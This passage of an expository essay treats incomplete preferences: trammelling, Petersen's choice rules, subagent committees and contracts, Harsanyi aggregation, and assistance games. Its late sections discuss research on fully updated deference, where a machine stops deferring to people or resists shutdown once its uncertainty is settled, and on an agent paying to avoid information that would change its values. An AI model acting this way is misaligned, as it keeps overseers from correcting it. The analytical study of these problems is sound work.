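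Resolute choice would block the pump, but the agent would have to refuse Y at a moment when it strictly preferred Y. Under Thornley's policy, the town adviser never has to do that. An agent that fills its gaps cautiously can therefore need more resolve than if it had left them open. Picking a single probability distribution avoids this particular pump, and anyone who finds the argument convincing has a reason to complete their preferences that way.

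### How refusals accumulate

An agent might also fill its gaps gradually, through the choices it has already made, a process called trammelling. For example, the town adviser has no preference between the library and the reduced park. But once it has given up the full park for the library, Thornley's policy forbids it from choosing the reduced park, so from then on it will act as if it ranked the library higher.

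Thornley gives an exact condition for the process to finish. The agent's preferences become complete in effect if and only if, for every pair of options with a gap between them, the agent has turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the pair. The adviser has met this condition for the library and the reduced park by turning down the full park. It can't do the same for the library and the full park, because none of the three projects is better than either of them. If someone proposed a better park, with an outdoor gym, and the town turned that down too, the full park would be ruled out and this gap would also close. Thornley expects that closing every gap could take a very long time and might never happen.

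### Choosing between whole plans

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replaces the rule about past refusals with a rule for choosing plans, and proves what the new rule achieves. It builds on Strong Maximality, a way of choosing from a single list that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Under Strong Maximality, the agent first strikes out every option it likes less than some other option on the list, then anything it considers exactly as good as an option already struck out.

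Strong Maximality requires only that preferences be Suzumura consistent, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. It means that no cycle of options, each at least as good as the next, contains a strict preference. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if this condition holds. The same condition determines whether a completion exists, and the majority committee fails it.

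Petersen's extension, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans for a whole series of choices. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and keeps those that Strong Maximality allows. It then removes any plan that was worse, at an earlier point, than another plan available then, and may follow any that remain. The history only narrows the choice among plans that the agent's current preferences permit, so the rule never requires the agent to act against a preference.

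In the developer's two-step offer, both the rule and Thornley's policy allow the adviser to keep the park or stop at the library, but not to end up with the reduced park.

The rule does better for the agent that preferred X to Y and Y to Z but had a gap between X and Z. Thornley's policy could leave that agent with Z. If the agent instead applies the rule to all three options at the outset, it rules out Y because it prefers X, rules out Z because it prefers Y, and takes X.

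Petersen's results cover both forcing and non-forcing money pumps. When all outcomes are known, a Suzumura-consistent agent that applies Strong Maximality to one choice at a time can't be forced into a sure loss, though its choices may still lead to one. An agent that looks ahead with the dynamic rule avoids both kinds of money pump. It ends up only with outcomes it would have accepted at the start, and its later judgments of what is acceptable agree with its earlier ones.

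These results extend to uncertain events. If the agent just picks a plan and starts on it, the proof requires that an event's probability not depend on what the agent intends to do afterwards. This restriction isn't needed if the agent reasons backwards from its later choices. The comparison with earlier plans is still necessary, because reasoning backwards with plain Strong Maximality is not enough.

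The proofs assume that the agent's probabilities are precise and that the gaps are only in how desirable it finds the outcomes. They therefore apply better to an adviser that can't weigh health against learning than to a policymaker who can't put a number on the chance of rain.

### Options that nobody foresaw

An agent can compare plans only if it knows what might be offered. Petersen also considers agents that take a choice to be final and then discover that it leads to another. If the further choices only rearrange options the agent already knew about, no trammelling occurs, and the agent remains free to end up with any outcome that was acceptable at the start.

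The case is different when a new option appears after the choice. Suppose the town swaps the park for the library, believing this settles the matter, and a developer then proposes the reduced park for the first time. The adviser has to keep the library so that the town doesn't end up with something worse than the park it gave up. Nobody had compared any plan involving the reduced park when the town made the swap, so we can't say the original decision covered it. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

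A new option can also reveal that an earlier choice was a mistake. If the town gives up the park and then learns that it could have had a much better one on the same site, it has missed out. An agent with complete preferences and the same information could have made the same mistake, so Petersen attributes it to ignorance and not to the gaps in the town's preferences.

The trammelling has limits. If preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent can still choose freely, however many choices it has already made, whenever the available options are unranked against each other and none of them is worse than any other option. The park and the library meet this condition as long as nobody proposes a better version of either. If the options also fall into classes, with a ranking inside each class and none between classes, the agent can still choose freely among the best options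 in each class, so there are at least as many of these options as there are classes.

That second guarantee fits the adviser's three projects, with the two versions of the park in one class and the library in another. But it fails if we add the option of leaving the site derelict. Both voices rank a derelict site below the park and the library, so it would have to belong to both classes. The guarantee based on unbeaten options still applies, but it would give less protection if residents could always think of a slightly better park, because then no park would be unbeaten. Petersen leaves cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events for later work.

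### Whether the gap closes at the start

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, read Petersen's post and thought its argument about foreseen options missed the point. In his view, all the trammelling happens at the very beginning, when the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans. From then on, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. We may not know in advance which plan it will pick, but that doesn't mean its gaps have survived. The objection fits *Why Not Subagents?*, which holds that agents with gaps tend to make advance commitments that fill those gaps.

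Petersen's reply depends on separating what an agent may do from what it must do and what it actually does. In Petersen's example, a hungry and thirsty mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. But we can't conclude that it preferred the hay, because both plans were permissible before it moved. If we put it back where it started, it might walk to the water.

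The same test applies to the adviser. Suppose it picks the library from a list that also contains both versions of the park. A completion that ranks the library above the full park fits this choice, but the adviser might pick the full park from the same list next time. A completion that treats the two as equal allows either choice but fails the small-improvement test. If the next list adds an improved library, this completion predicts that the adviser will always pick it, but the adviser might still pick the park. Petersen argues that preferences are useful for predicting what an agent will do next, and that only the description with gaps predicts correctly for both lists.

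A critic in the same discussion replied that we can always explain a choice afterwards as the work of an agent with complete preferences, so we might as well build that agent. We can explain any single run this way, but the explanation doesn't help us predict the next run, so it supports collapse only in the trivial sense.

Wentworth is right that somebody who deals with the agent after it has chosen a plan cares about what it does from then on, and is not much reassured that it could have chosen differently. The mule example can obscure this. How serious the problem is depends on how firmly the agent keeps to its plan. A resolute agent carries out whatever it picked. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent that keeps reconsidering may switch to any other plan that was acceptable at the start and is still open. An adviser that has settled on the library may therefore accept the full park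 if someone offers it back, and only the reduced park stays forbidden. One way to tell these agents apart is to see whether the adviser would give anything up to stop others from reopening the question. If it has no preference between the park and the library, it has no reason to.

Another objection concerns intermediate choices. Suppose the adviser can't rank the park against the library, but knows that it could later exchange the library for a park with a gym. It has to choose the library, because taking the plain park would mean giving up the chance of a better one. Petersen answers that the adviser may still end up with either the library or the park with a gym, so the gap between those outcomes remains. That answers the charge of trammelling, but it also means that a gap between two outcomes doesn't make an agent neutral about every step that leads to them. An observer who saw only the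 first step could easily mistake it for a preference for the library over the plain park.

### Which account fits a long conversation

Wentworth's objection and Petersen's reply about what was permissible beforehand apply most directly to an agent that can survey its plans at the start. The participants in a short meeting about a fixed list of projects may be able to do this. In a long conversation, people propose things nobody had thought of, so the participants can't choose at the outset between plans they can't yet describe. Petersen thinks the results on unforeseen options are especially likely to apply to complex real-world decisions, where an agent may be entirely wrong about what choices lie ahead.

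On that account, gaps close one at a time, and the order of the conversation determines which way they close. Suppose one town gives up the full park for the library and later hears about the reduced park. It must keep the library, because the reduced park is worse than the full park it turned down. Another town, whose adviser has the same scores, starts with an improved library that scores 7 for learning instead of 6. It gives this up for the reduced park and later hears about the plain library. It must keep the reduced park, because the plain library is worse than the improved one it turned down.

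Both towns must finally choose between the plain library and the reduced park, and they must choose differently. A function over the projects, fixed before either conversation, could allow for both decisions only if it scored the two projects equally, and then it would predict neither. Adding each conversation's history to the function would solve this problem, but it would mean giving up the as-if claim.

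Late in either conversation, one ranking may still predict most of what the adviser does, because the adviser has turned down so many options. A designer who wants the gaps to last therefore has to consider how long the conversation will run and which options people are likely to propose. The bounds protect the choice between the best park and the best library, but may not protect a choice between two lesser options, even if that is the choice the designer cares about.

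## Committees whose members can veto

Suppose the town replaces the adviser with a committee of two, one member for health and one for learning, who score the projects exactly as the adviser's two voices did. Either member may veto any change to the existing plan.

In 2019 John Wentworth argued that committees like this are often a better model of capable agents than a single maximiser, with financial markets as a leading example. Traders refuse deals that leave them worse off, which makes a market hard to exploit. But a market generally has no utility function, because the deals it will accept depend on which traders hold the wealth, and that depends on earlier deals. The town's committee has no utility function either, as the small-improvement test showed. Still, no series of swaps it accepts can return it to its starting option at a loss, because it accepts no swap that lowers a member's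 score.

### How many members it takes

Wentworth claims that for any transitive preferences over a finite list of options, with or without gaps, there is a committee of members with complete rankings that accepts exactly the swaps the agent prefers. One way to build it is to include a member for every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences. If the agent prefers X to Y, all the members do too, so they accept a swap from Y to X. If the agent has a gap between X and Y, some members rank X higher and others rank Y higher, so at least one member vetoes a swap in either direction.

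Such a committee is usually larger than it needs to be. Mathematicians call the smallest sufficient number of rankings the order dimension. The town adviser's preferences have three strict completions, with the library above both versions of the park, between them or below them. The first and last, which are the rankings of the learning and health members, are enough to reproduce the adviser's preferences. One ranking is too few because it would leave no gaps, so the order dimension is 2.

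Some preferences need more members. Suppose a town can build one or two of three facilities: a pool, a library and a park. It prefers any pair to either facility in that pair, and has no other preferences. It has a gap between the pool alone and the library with the park, so some member must rank the pool higher. Some member must likewise rank the library alone above the pool with the park. One member can't do both, because they would have to rank the pool above the library with the park, that pair above the library, the library above the pool with the park, and that pair above the pool, which is circular. The same argument applies to any two of the facilities, so each needs its own member, and the order dimension is 3.

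Order dimension is the number of members we need to describe the behaviour, which may differ from the number that exist. A council of twenty could have an order dimension of 2, and so could a program that contains nothing resembling a health member and a learning member. The committee is an as-if description, just as a utility function can be. Wentworth accepted a reader's point that this description relies mostly on the unanimity rule.

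The model can also handle preferences that depend on the past. A traveller might prefer New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. A committee can represent the traveller if we count "New York via Washington" and "New York via Philadelphia" as different options. But as with utility functions, we could fit any behaviour by splitting options without limit.

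### Trading vetoes away

In *Why Not Subagents?*, published four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew the argument. A vetoing committee takes no losses, but it can pass up gains that all its members would welcome. Their example is two friends choosing a pizza, and the town's three projects have the same structure.

Suppose the members meet before they know which plan the town will inherit from the previous council. They agree that there is a ¼ chance of the reduced park and a ¾ chance of the library. If the town inherits the reduced park, a developer will offer to swap it for the library, and the health member will veto the swap. If the town inherits the library, the developer will offer to swap it for the full park, and the learning member will veto that. The town therefore keeps whichever plan it inherits.

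The members could sign a contract in which the health member gives up the veto on replacing the reduced park with the library. In return, the learning member agrees to a random draw with a ⅓ chance of having to let the full park replace the library.

If the town inherits the reduced park, it now ends up with the library. If it inherits the library, it moves to the full park one time in three, so the full park's overall chance is ¾ × ⅓ = ¼. The library's chance is ¼ + ¾ × ⅔ = ¾, the same as before.

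| Arrangement | Reduced park | Library | Park | Expected health | Expected learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetoes | ¼ | ¾ | 0 | 2.75 | 5.0 |
| Contract | 0 | ¾ | ¼ | 3.0 | 5.25 |

In effect, the contract replaces the reduced park with the full one, which both members prefer. They didn't need to agree on how much health is worth a point of learning.

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same method whenever an agent prefers B to A but has a gap between C and each of them. They call such preferences "strongly incomplete", and the small-improvement test detects them. One member waives a veto for certain, and the members set the probability of the other waiver so that C stays as likely as it was at the start. The only change is that some probability moves from A to B. If the town's chance of inheriting the reduced park had been higher, at ¾, the learning member would have waived for certain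 and the health member with a chance of ⅓.

If no strong gaps remain, a utility function fits the preferences, because any other gaps can count as ties. In the town, if the draw leaves the learning member's veto in place, the committee ranks the library and the full park above the reduced park, and keeps whichever of those two it has. If the draw removes the veto, the committee ranks the full park first, the library second and the reduced park last. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that members have reason to keep making contracts until the committee is a utility maximiser.

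This would be an as-if collapse only from the time of the contract onwards. Until the members have negotiated and made the draw, their scores don't determine which ranking the committee will follow. The contract also completes the ranking only for the projects it lists. If someone later proposes a park with an outdoor gym, the learning member may veto it as a replacement for the library, and the health member may veto the reverse swap. Both members accept the gym as an addition to the plain park, so the committee has a strong gap again and needs another contract. If the conversation keeps producing new proposals, the negotiations might never finish.

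### What a complete ranking would have to look like

If a committee does arrive at a complete ranking, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 restricts its form. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give an accessible account. The theorem requires the following:

- Each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms of expected utility.
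- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If a lottery is at least as good as another for every member, the group ranks it at least as high, and ranks it higher if it is also better for some member.

The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

V(X) = c + w₁V₁(X) + … + wₙVₙ(X),

where c is a constant and the weights are the same for every lottery X. Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes, but others have since proved the result in several ways.

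Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof uses fruit. Ann might get an apple and Bob a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Set the group's utility at 0 when both get coconuts, and compare two lotteries. In one, a coin decides whether Ann and Bob both get their fruit or both get coconuts. In the other, the coin decides which of them gets their fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both lotteries, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Since neither cares which lottery they face, the group must be indifferent as well:

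½V(apple, strawberry) = ½V(apple, coconut) + ½V(coconut, strawberry).

The value of giving Ann and Bob their fruit is therefore the sum of the values of giving it to each separately. When only Ann's fruit varies, the group must rank lotteries as Ann does, so its utility is a fixed multiple of Ann's. The same is true of Bob, and these multiples are the weights.

Someone who cares about equality might object to the comparison, because the first lottery treats Ann and Bob alike however the coin lands and the second never does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept unanimity between known outcomes but reject it between risky prospects. The town's contract relies on the kind these philosophers reject, because both members gain on average but one of them loses in every swap.

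Give health a weight of w and learning a weight of 1 − w. The park scores 6w + 3(1 − w), and the library scores 2w + 6(1 − w), so the park scores higher when w exceeds 3/7. By a similar calculation, the reduced park beats the library when w exceeds 4/7. Each range of weights leads to different decisions about the developer's offers.

| Weight on health | Ranking | Expected health | Expected learning |
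|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | Library, park, reduced park | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Between 3/7 and 4/7 | Park, library, reduced park | 5.0 | 3.75 |
| Above 4/7 | Park, reduced park, library | 5.75 | 2.75 |

Without an agreement, members with vetoes could expect 2.75 for health and 5.0 for learning, and every row of this table leaves one of them worse off than that. The contract fits only a weight of exactly 3/7, at which the park and the library tie. The bargain leads the committee to choose the park one time in three, but a maximiser with that weight has no reason to do so rather than choose it always or never.

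Harsanyi's theorem also can't establish that a committee must be a maximiser, because it assumes that the group's preferences are complete. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, drop that assumption and still get a sum, but its terms need not be single numbers. In the original town adviser example, the health voice contributes (6, 0) to the park and the learning voice contributes (0, 3), which makes (6, 3). The library's total is (2, 6). Neither total is at least as high as the other in both places, so the park and the library remain unranked. Adding up the members' concerns therefore need not produce an overall ranking.

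Relaxing the unanimity condition makes less difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if a group has a utility function and violates the condition only slightly, that function is still close to a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

### Members who expect different things

The theorem also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows what happens when they don't. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

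Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. But both would rather the robot gave the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green, since each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights produce this policy. The robot gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below ⅓, gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above ⅔, and splits the cake in between. At exactly ⅓ or ⅔, the robot is indifferent between two of these divisions. Critch proved that no policy produced by fixed weights gives both of them 27.

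In general, if a robot's policy cannot be improved for one party without making it worse for another, the robot must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and shift priority towards whoever better predicts its observations. After observations o, party j's weight is proportional to wⱼPⱼ(o), its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to those observations. If everyone gives the same probabilities, the weights stay fixed and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's formula. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) compares the process to settling a bet. The cake's colour affects how much priority the robot gives Alice and Bob because they predicted it differently, even though neither cares about the colour itself.

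For this reason, the town may be left with no contract that both members will sign. Suppose the health member thinks there is a ½ chance of inheriting the reduced park, while the learning member still thinks it is ¼. The health member then expects to lose more by waiving, and will sign only if the learning member waives with probability above ¾. The learning member will accept no more than 4/9. Smaller waivers don't help, because the members still disagree about the acceptable ratio between the two waivers.

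With equal starting weights, Critch's rule leads to the same choices as the vetoes. If the town inherits the reduced park, the weights shift in the ratio ½ to ¼. Health then has weight ⅔, which is above 4/7, so the town keeps the reduced park. If it inherits the library, the ratio is ½ to ¾. Health then has weight 2/5, which is below 3/7, so the town keeps the library. The refusal that looked wasteful when the members shared their beliefs is the best they can do together when their beliefs differ.

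Critch's robot is still a maximiser. Critch also proved that it behaves optimally in a single imaginary problem, which starts with a hidden coin flip. On one result, the world works as Alice believes and her utility counts. On the other, it works as Bob believes and his counts. The function the robot maximises is fixed in advance and yields predictions that could fail, so it isn't trivial. But its value depends on the imaginary coin as well as the outcome, and it provides no fixed ranking of ways to divide a cake. This case falls between the trivial and as-if senses of collapse.

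Members may also differ in how much they care about the future. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Playing forever totals 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing today before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the totals are the same, so it plays again, and it keeps doing so every day and ends up with 1.00.

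Pitis proved that no fixed rule for combining such aims can always avoid this problem unless the rule depends on the past. A single objective can cover both aims, but only if it depends on what has already happened, so that the value of another day's play varies with how much the agent has already played.

### Whether members would sign and keep the contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their own argument. One is that the members consider only the swap on offer when they use their vetoes, but look much further ahead when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could make sense if a designer, or a process such as evolution, settles the members' preferences beforehand. If the members always look ahead, they will value a project partly for the swaps it makes possible. Those values change as time runs out or news arrives, so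 the contract must set a policy for different circumstances instead of a single ranking.

The contract must also bind the members, because once the town has inherited a plan, one of them can only lose by keeping the agreement. If the plan is the reduced park, the health member has to accept a drop from 5 to 2. If it is the library and the draw has gone against the learning member, that member has to accept a drop from 6 to 3. Even before anyone knows the plan, each member would do better to keep their veto while the other waives theirs. The table gives each member's expected change compared with both keeping their vetoes.

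| | Learning waives with chance ⅓ | Learning keeps the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Health waives | Health +0.25, learning +0.25 | Health −0.75, learning +1.00 |
| Health keeps the veto | Health +1.00, learning −0.75 | No change |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both cooperated. A court or a long working relationship might enforce the contract. A committee that meets once, or meets only after the town has inherited its plan, may remain blocked by its members' vetoes.

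Members who can enforce an agreement still have to choose one. If the health member waives for certain, both members gain as long as the learning member's chance of waiving is between ¼ and 4/9. The health member prefers a chance near 4/9 and the learning member one near ¼. Keeping the library's chance constant gives ⅓, but neither has to accept that as the fair solution. Either may hold out for more until the talks fail, or lie about their scores to get better terms. Critch lists honesty and the parties' fallback options among the open problems for a theory of negotiation.

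Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who hold that most markets have no utility function. They argue that if this is true, somebody could earn a fee by arranging the missing contracts. That is a good reason to expect some of these contracts to be arranged, but if one stays missing, it may cost more to arrange and enforce than it would earn.

The number of options matters too. If the park and the library were the only projects, any change in their chances would help one member and harm the other, so the members would have nothing to trade. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar limit in a different model. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and measure its utility by the logarithm of the probability it gives to an outcome. They proved that combining agents cannot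 make every member strictly better off if there are only two outcomes, or if the combination averages the members' probabilities. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain if the combination multiplies the members' probabilities, each raised to a power set by that member's weight.

### Avoiding the loss without a contract

Thornley replied that the argument tests only one way of choosing with gaps, the short-sighted veto. Suppose the town has the reduced park and knows that it will be able to swap it for the library, and then the library for the full park. A vetoing committee keeps the reduced park. Under a forward-looking version of Thornley's policy, an adviser won't settle for the reduced park when it could get the full park. It accepts the library, and may then stop there or go on to the full park. It avoids the loss without ranking the library against the full park.

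Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that an agent can treat uncertain future offers as a lottery and apply the same policy to it. If the agent knows that a better lottery is available, it will take it. If it doesn't know, it won't notice what it has missed, so the missed gain gives it no reason to change its preferences. Someone with more foresight than the agent could still fill the gaps in its preferences in advance. But the argument from losses was supposed to show that capable agents would do this for themselves.

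Even a far-sighted designer can't always help by filling a gap. Suppose a short-sighted adviser will choose the park with probability p and the library otherwise. In half of all cases, choosing the library would lead to an offer of an improved park. In the other half, choosing the park would lead to an offer of an improved library. The adviser misses an improvement with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is, so making it always choose the park, or always the library, doesn't change that probability. To reduce these losses, the designer would have to make the adviser look ahead, and the adviser could then use Thornley's policy.

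Some of Thornley's critics suspected that an agent with such a policy would look exactly like one with complete preferences. Thornley gave a counterexample. The agent may swap the park for the library, swap back again, and then refuse an improved library, which an agent that was merely indifferent between the two projects would accept. (Thornley did concede that an agent with gaps may not mind if someone fills them, since it will then make only choices that its old preferences allowed.)

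The reply is convincing for a single adviser, but less so for a committee whose members pursue their own scores. If the town gives up the reduced park, the learning member may insist on stopping at the library, leaving the health member with a score of 2 instead of 5. A health member who foresees this will veto the first swap. The two could follow Thornley's policy only if they trusted each other or had an enforceable agreement. The contract argument is weaker for a single agent. Real committee members can have reasons to bargain, but when the committee only describes gaps in one agent's preferences, the agent may contain no separate parties who could bargain.

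### Persuading instead of trading

The members' scores stay the same in all these models. Alice still wants cake after losing the bet, and the learning member still prefers the library after waiving the veto. Suppose instead a teacher persuades the learning member that children would learn more in the park than in the library, and the member raises the park's learning score from 3 to 7. Both members now prefer the park. The health member gets a score of 6 instead of 2 without giving anything up, and nobody has to enforce the result.

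Harsanyi's theorem can describe the committee both before and after this conversation, but with different utilities in the sum. A weight of 0.4 on health puts the library first under the old scores and the park first under the new ones. If the teacher only supplied facts about how children learn, we could explain the change as a better estimate of something the member valued all along. Critch treats such exchanges of information as an open problem. The theorem about shifting weights applies only after the parties have learned each other's beliefs and finished adjusting their own in response. If the teacher instead changed what the member counts as learning, the model has no fixed utility for that member to start from.

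A veto also differs from an objection in a dialogue because the member who casts it needn't explain it. In Modgil's dialogues, a claim loses if its speaker can't answer "why?". When the health member waives a veto, the library is still worse for health. If waiving means keeping quiet about this, the members are withholding a relevant argument, and Modgil's guarantee about the outcome no longer applies. They could instead state the objection and answer it by pointing to their agreement. But then the agreement is an argument too, and a resident who never signed it can ask why it should settle the matter.

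Trading and persuasion may be hard to tell apart, even for the agent itself. Critch suggests that if a person's mind works like the cake-dividing robot, shifting priority towards the side that predicted better might feel like finding the answer to a moral question. *Coalitional agency* describes agents whose goals bargain with one another and change over time. In such an agent, a goal can keep influence it secured early, even after other goals have become much more intelligent. A conclusion that seems to come from argument could therefore partly reflect an old bargain.

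Letting the learning member decide alone can show whether the teacher persuaded them. If so, they will choose the park, but if they accepted it only because of a contract or a lost bet, they will choose the library once the agreement no longer binds them.

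## Dialogue that learns an aim and dialogue that changes one

A teacher might win over the learning member by supplying facts or by changing what the member cares about. If facts alone won the member over, the member had the same aim throughout, and the conversation only helped the member pursue it. Some researchers design machines whose conversations are all of this first kind. These machines are built to maximise an objective, and they ask questions because they are uncertain what that objective is.

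### Asking in order to find out what someone wants

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models help as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an assistance game. A parameter θ, fixed throughout the game, determines how much each result is worth to the person. The person knows θ, but the robot knows only how likely each possible value is. After every move both receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on θ, the state of the world s, and the actions of the person (aᴴ) and the robot (aᴿ). The robot's "fixed objective" is the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It can pursue this objective without taking on the person's desires. For example, if someone wants coffee every morning, the robot should learn to bring it, not to want coffee itself.

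Suppose a resident asks a program to book "the usual room" at the library, and two rooms fit the description. Booking the right room is worth 10 and booking the wrong one is worth nothing. The program could ask which room the resident means, but the time and annoyance would reduce the value by 1. If the likelier room has probability p, booking it immediately has an expected value of 10p, while asking first has a value of 10 − 1 = 9. The program should therefore ask only if p is below 0.9. Asking raises the expected value from 6 to 9 when p = 0.6, but lowers it from 9.5 to 9 when p = 0.95.

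The calculation changes if the resident can correct a mistake afterwards. If a correction reduces the value of the outcome by c, booking at once has an expected value of 10 − (1 − p)c. At p = 0.6, that is 9.2 when c = 2, so the program should book first and let the resident correct any mistake. When c = 5, it is 8, and the program should ask first.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison for requests in ordinary language. A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility by how well it fits the conversation. For each question it might ask, the assistant simulates the answers, adjusts the weights, finds the action that would then look best, and subtracts a penalty for the exchange from that action's value. It asks only if the result is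 better than acting now. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, against 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did better than a system that always asked.

A common alternative is to ask the question that reduces uncertainty the most. That can waste the user's time, because an answer may be very informative without affecting the decision. If both rooms suit chess and poetry equally well, asking which one the resident has in mind doesn't help the program choose a room.

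By design, the assistant collapses in both the internal and as-if senses, but its exchanges with people can still be subtle. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items of stationery, and a robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that watched this would infer only that θ is below ½. If it initially treated every value as equally likely, its average estimate would now be ¼, and it would make 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to the person, while the even split would have been worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, as long as the robot infers from this that the two are worth about the same.

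What the robot learns from an action therefore depends on what the person would have done if they had wanted something else. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats this dependence on the person's whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. The dependence makes the game look much like conversation, in which a listener learns more from a remark if they know what the speaker chose not to say.

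Yet the conversation matters only through what the robot comes to believe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ. Under such policies, two conversations that lead to the same state and the same belief lead to the same choice, regardless of who gave which reasons or whether anyone is now committed to them. By contrast, the town adviser's public argument against the swimming pool bound the adviser even though it had taught nobody anything new.

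A dialogue can still maximise a hidden objective when that objective changes over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers repeated interactions in which the person's preference or objective changes and only the person can observe it. The assistant has to infer the current objective from indirect signals, but the two still share that objective, and the algorithms search for the pair of policies that serves it best. An open-ended dialogue differs because the conversation itself causes some of the change in the person's objective.

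### When the questions run out

The room-booking program stops asking questions once no answer would be useful enough to justify the question. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that uncertainty would make machines leave decisions to people.

Suppose the program could also hand the booking over to the resident, who knows the right room but will struggle with the website, so the result is worth 7. At p = 0.6, handing over is better than guessing, which is worth 6, but asking and then booking is worth 9. Once the program has its answer, its own booking is worth 10 and the resident's is still worth 7, so it no longer has any reason to hand over. It can predict this at the start, so it already prefers a plan in which the resident never takes charge.

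Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the general form of this problem, mainly for machines that might resist being switched off. Any uncertainty that no observation could resolve gives the machine no reason to continue the dialogue. If the machine has learned all it can and still gives probability P(i) to each candidate utility function Uᵢ, it will maximise the average, Σ P(i)Uᵢ, which is itself a fixed utility function.

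This matters little for library rooms, but it becomes serious when every candidate is wrong. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes a hypothetical machine that plans to cover the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only what that colour is. It might consult people sincerely and at length, but no answer could persuade it to stop making paperclips, because none of its hypotheses is that people want it to stop.

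Defenders of assistance games reply that the fault lies in the list of candidate objectives and that updating is harmless. If the list includes what the person really wants, with a probability above zero, and the machine interprets the evidence correctly, then a machine that trusts its own judgement at the end will usually be right to. This answers the charge that uncertainty creates a danger of its own. But somebody still has to write a list that includes people's real objectives, along with an accurate account of how their words and choices reveal them.

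If people have no settled objective, nobody can write that list. *The Specification Trap* (2025) makes this objection to assistance games, arguing that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show how a robot can misjudge a person whose preferences are incomplete. In their model, the robot always leaves the final decision to a fully rational person, but it leaves the decision to a less reliable person only if it keeps track of its own uncertainty about what they want. Someone who has to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different days, and the robot will mistake this for unreliability. Residents who say "park" on Monday and "library" on Tuesday would seem to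 keep misjudging their own wishes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of people must allow for incomplete preferences.

### Foreseeing a change of aim

In an open-ended dialogue, what people say can change what an agent is trying to do. Armstrong (2015) observes in *Motivated Value Selection* that an agent that updates its values is selecting its future values. We can picture this as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to determine the values of the next. The earlier agents may well have preferences about what values the later ones have.

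Suppose a planner values a library at 10 and a park at 0. A public meeting has a 30% chance of reversing these values, and afterwards the planner will build whichever project it then prefers. Attending is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 by the planner's present values, and staying away is worth 10. It would therefore accept a loss of up to 3 to have the meeting cancelled.

A planner with a fixed aim has no such reason to avoid free information. If its aim is to help as many residents as possible, and the meeting might reveal that few of them read, it can still build the library afterwards. It will switch to the park only if the evidence makes the park look better by its existing aim. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a version of this for their assistant. If it considers enough possible actions, then ignoring any burden of asking, asking before it acts is never worse on average than acting immediately.

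This suggests another way to distinguish dialogue that learns an aim from dialogue that changes one. An agent may be protecting its aim from change if it pays to avoid relevant information that nobody else will hear and that takes no money or effort to absorb. The test isn't conclusive, since ambiguity-averse agents may also pay to keep an adviser's report out of a meeting.

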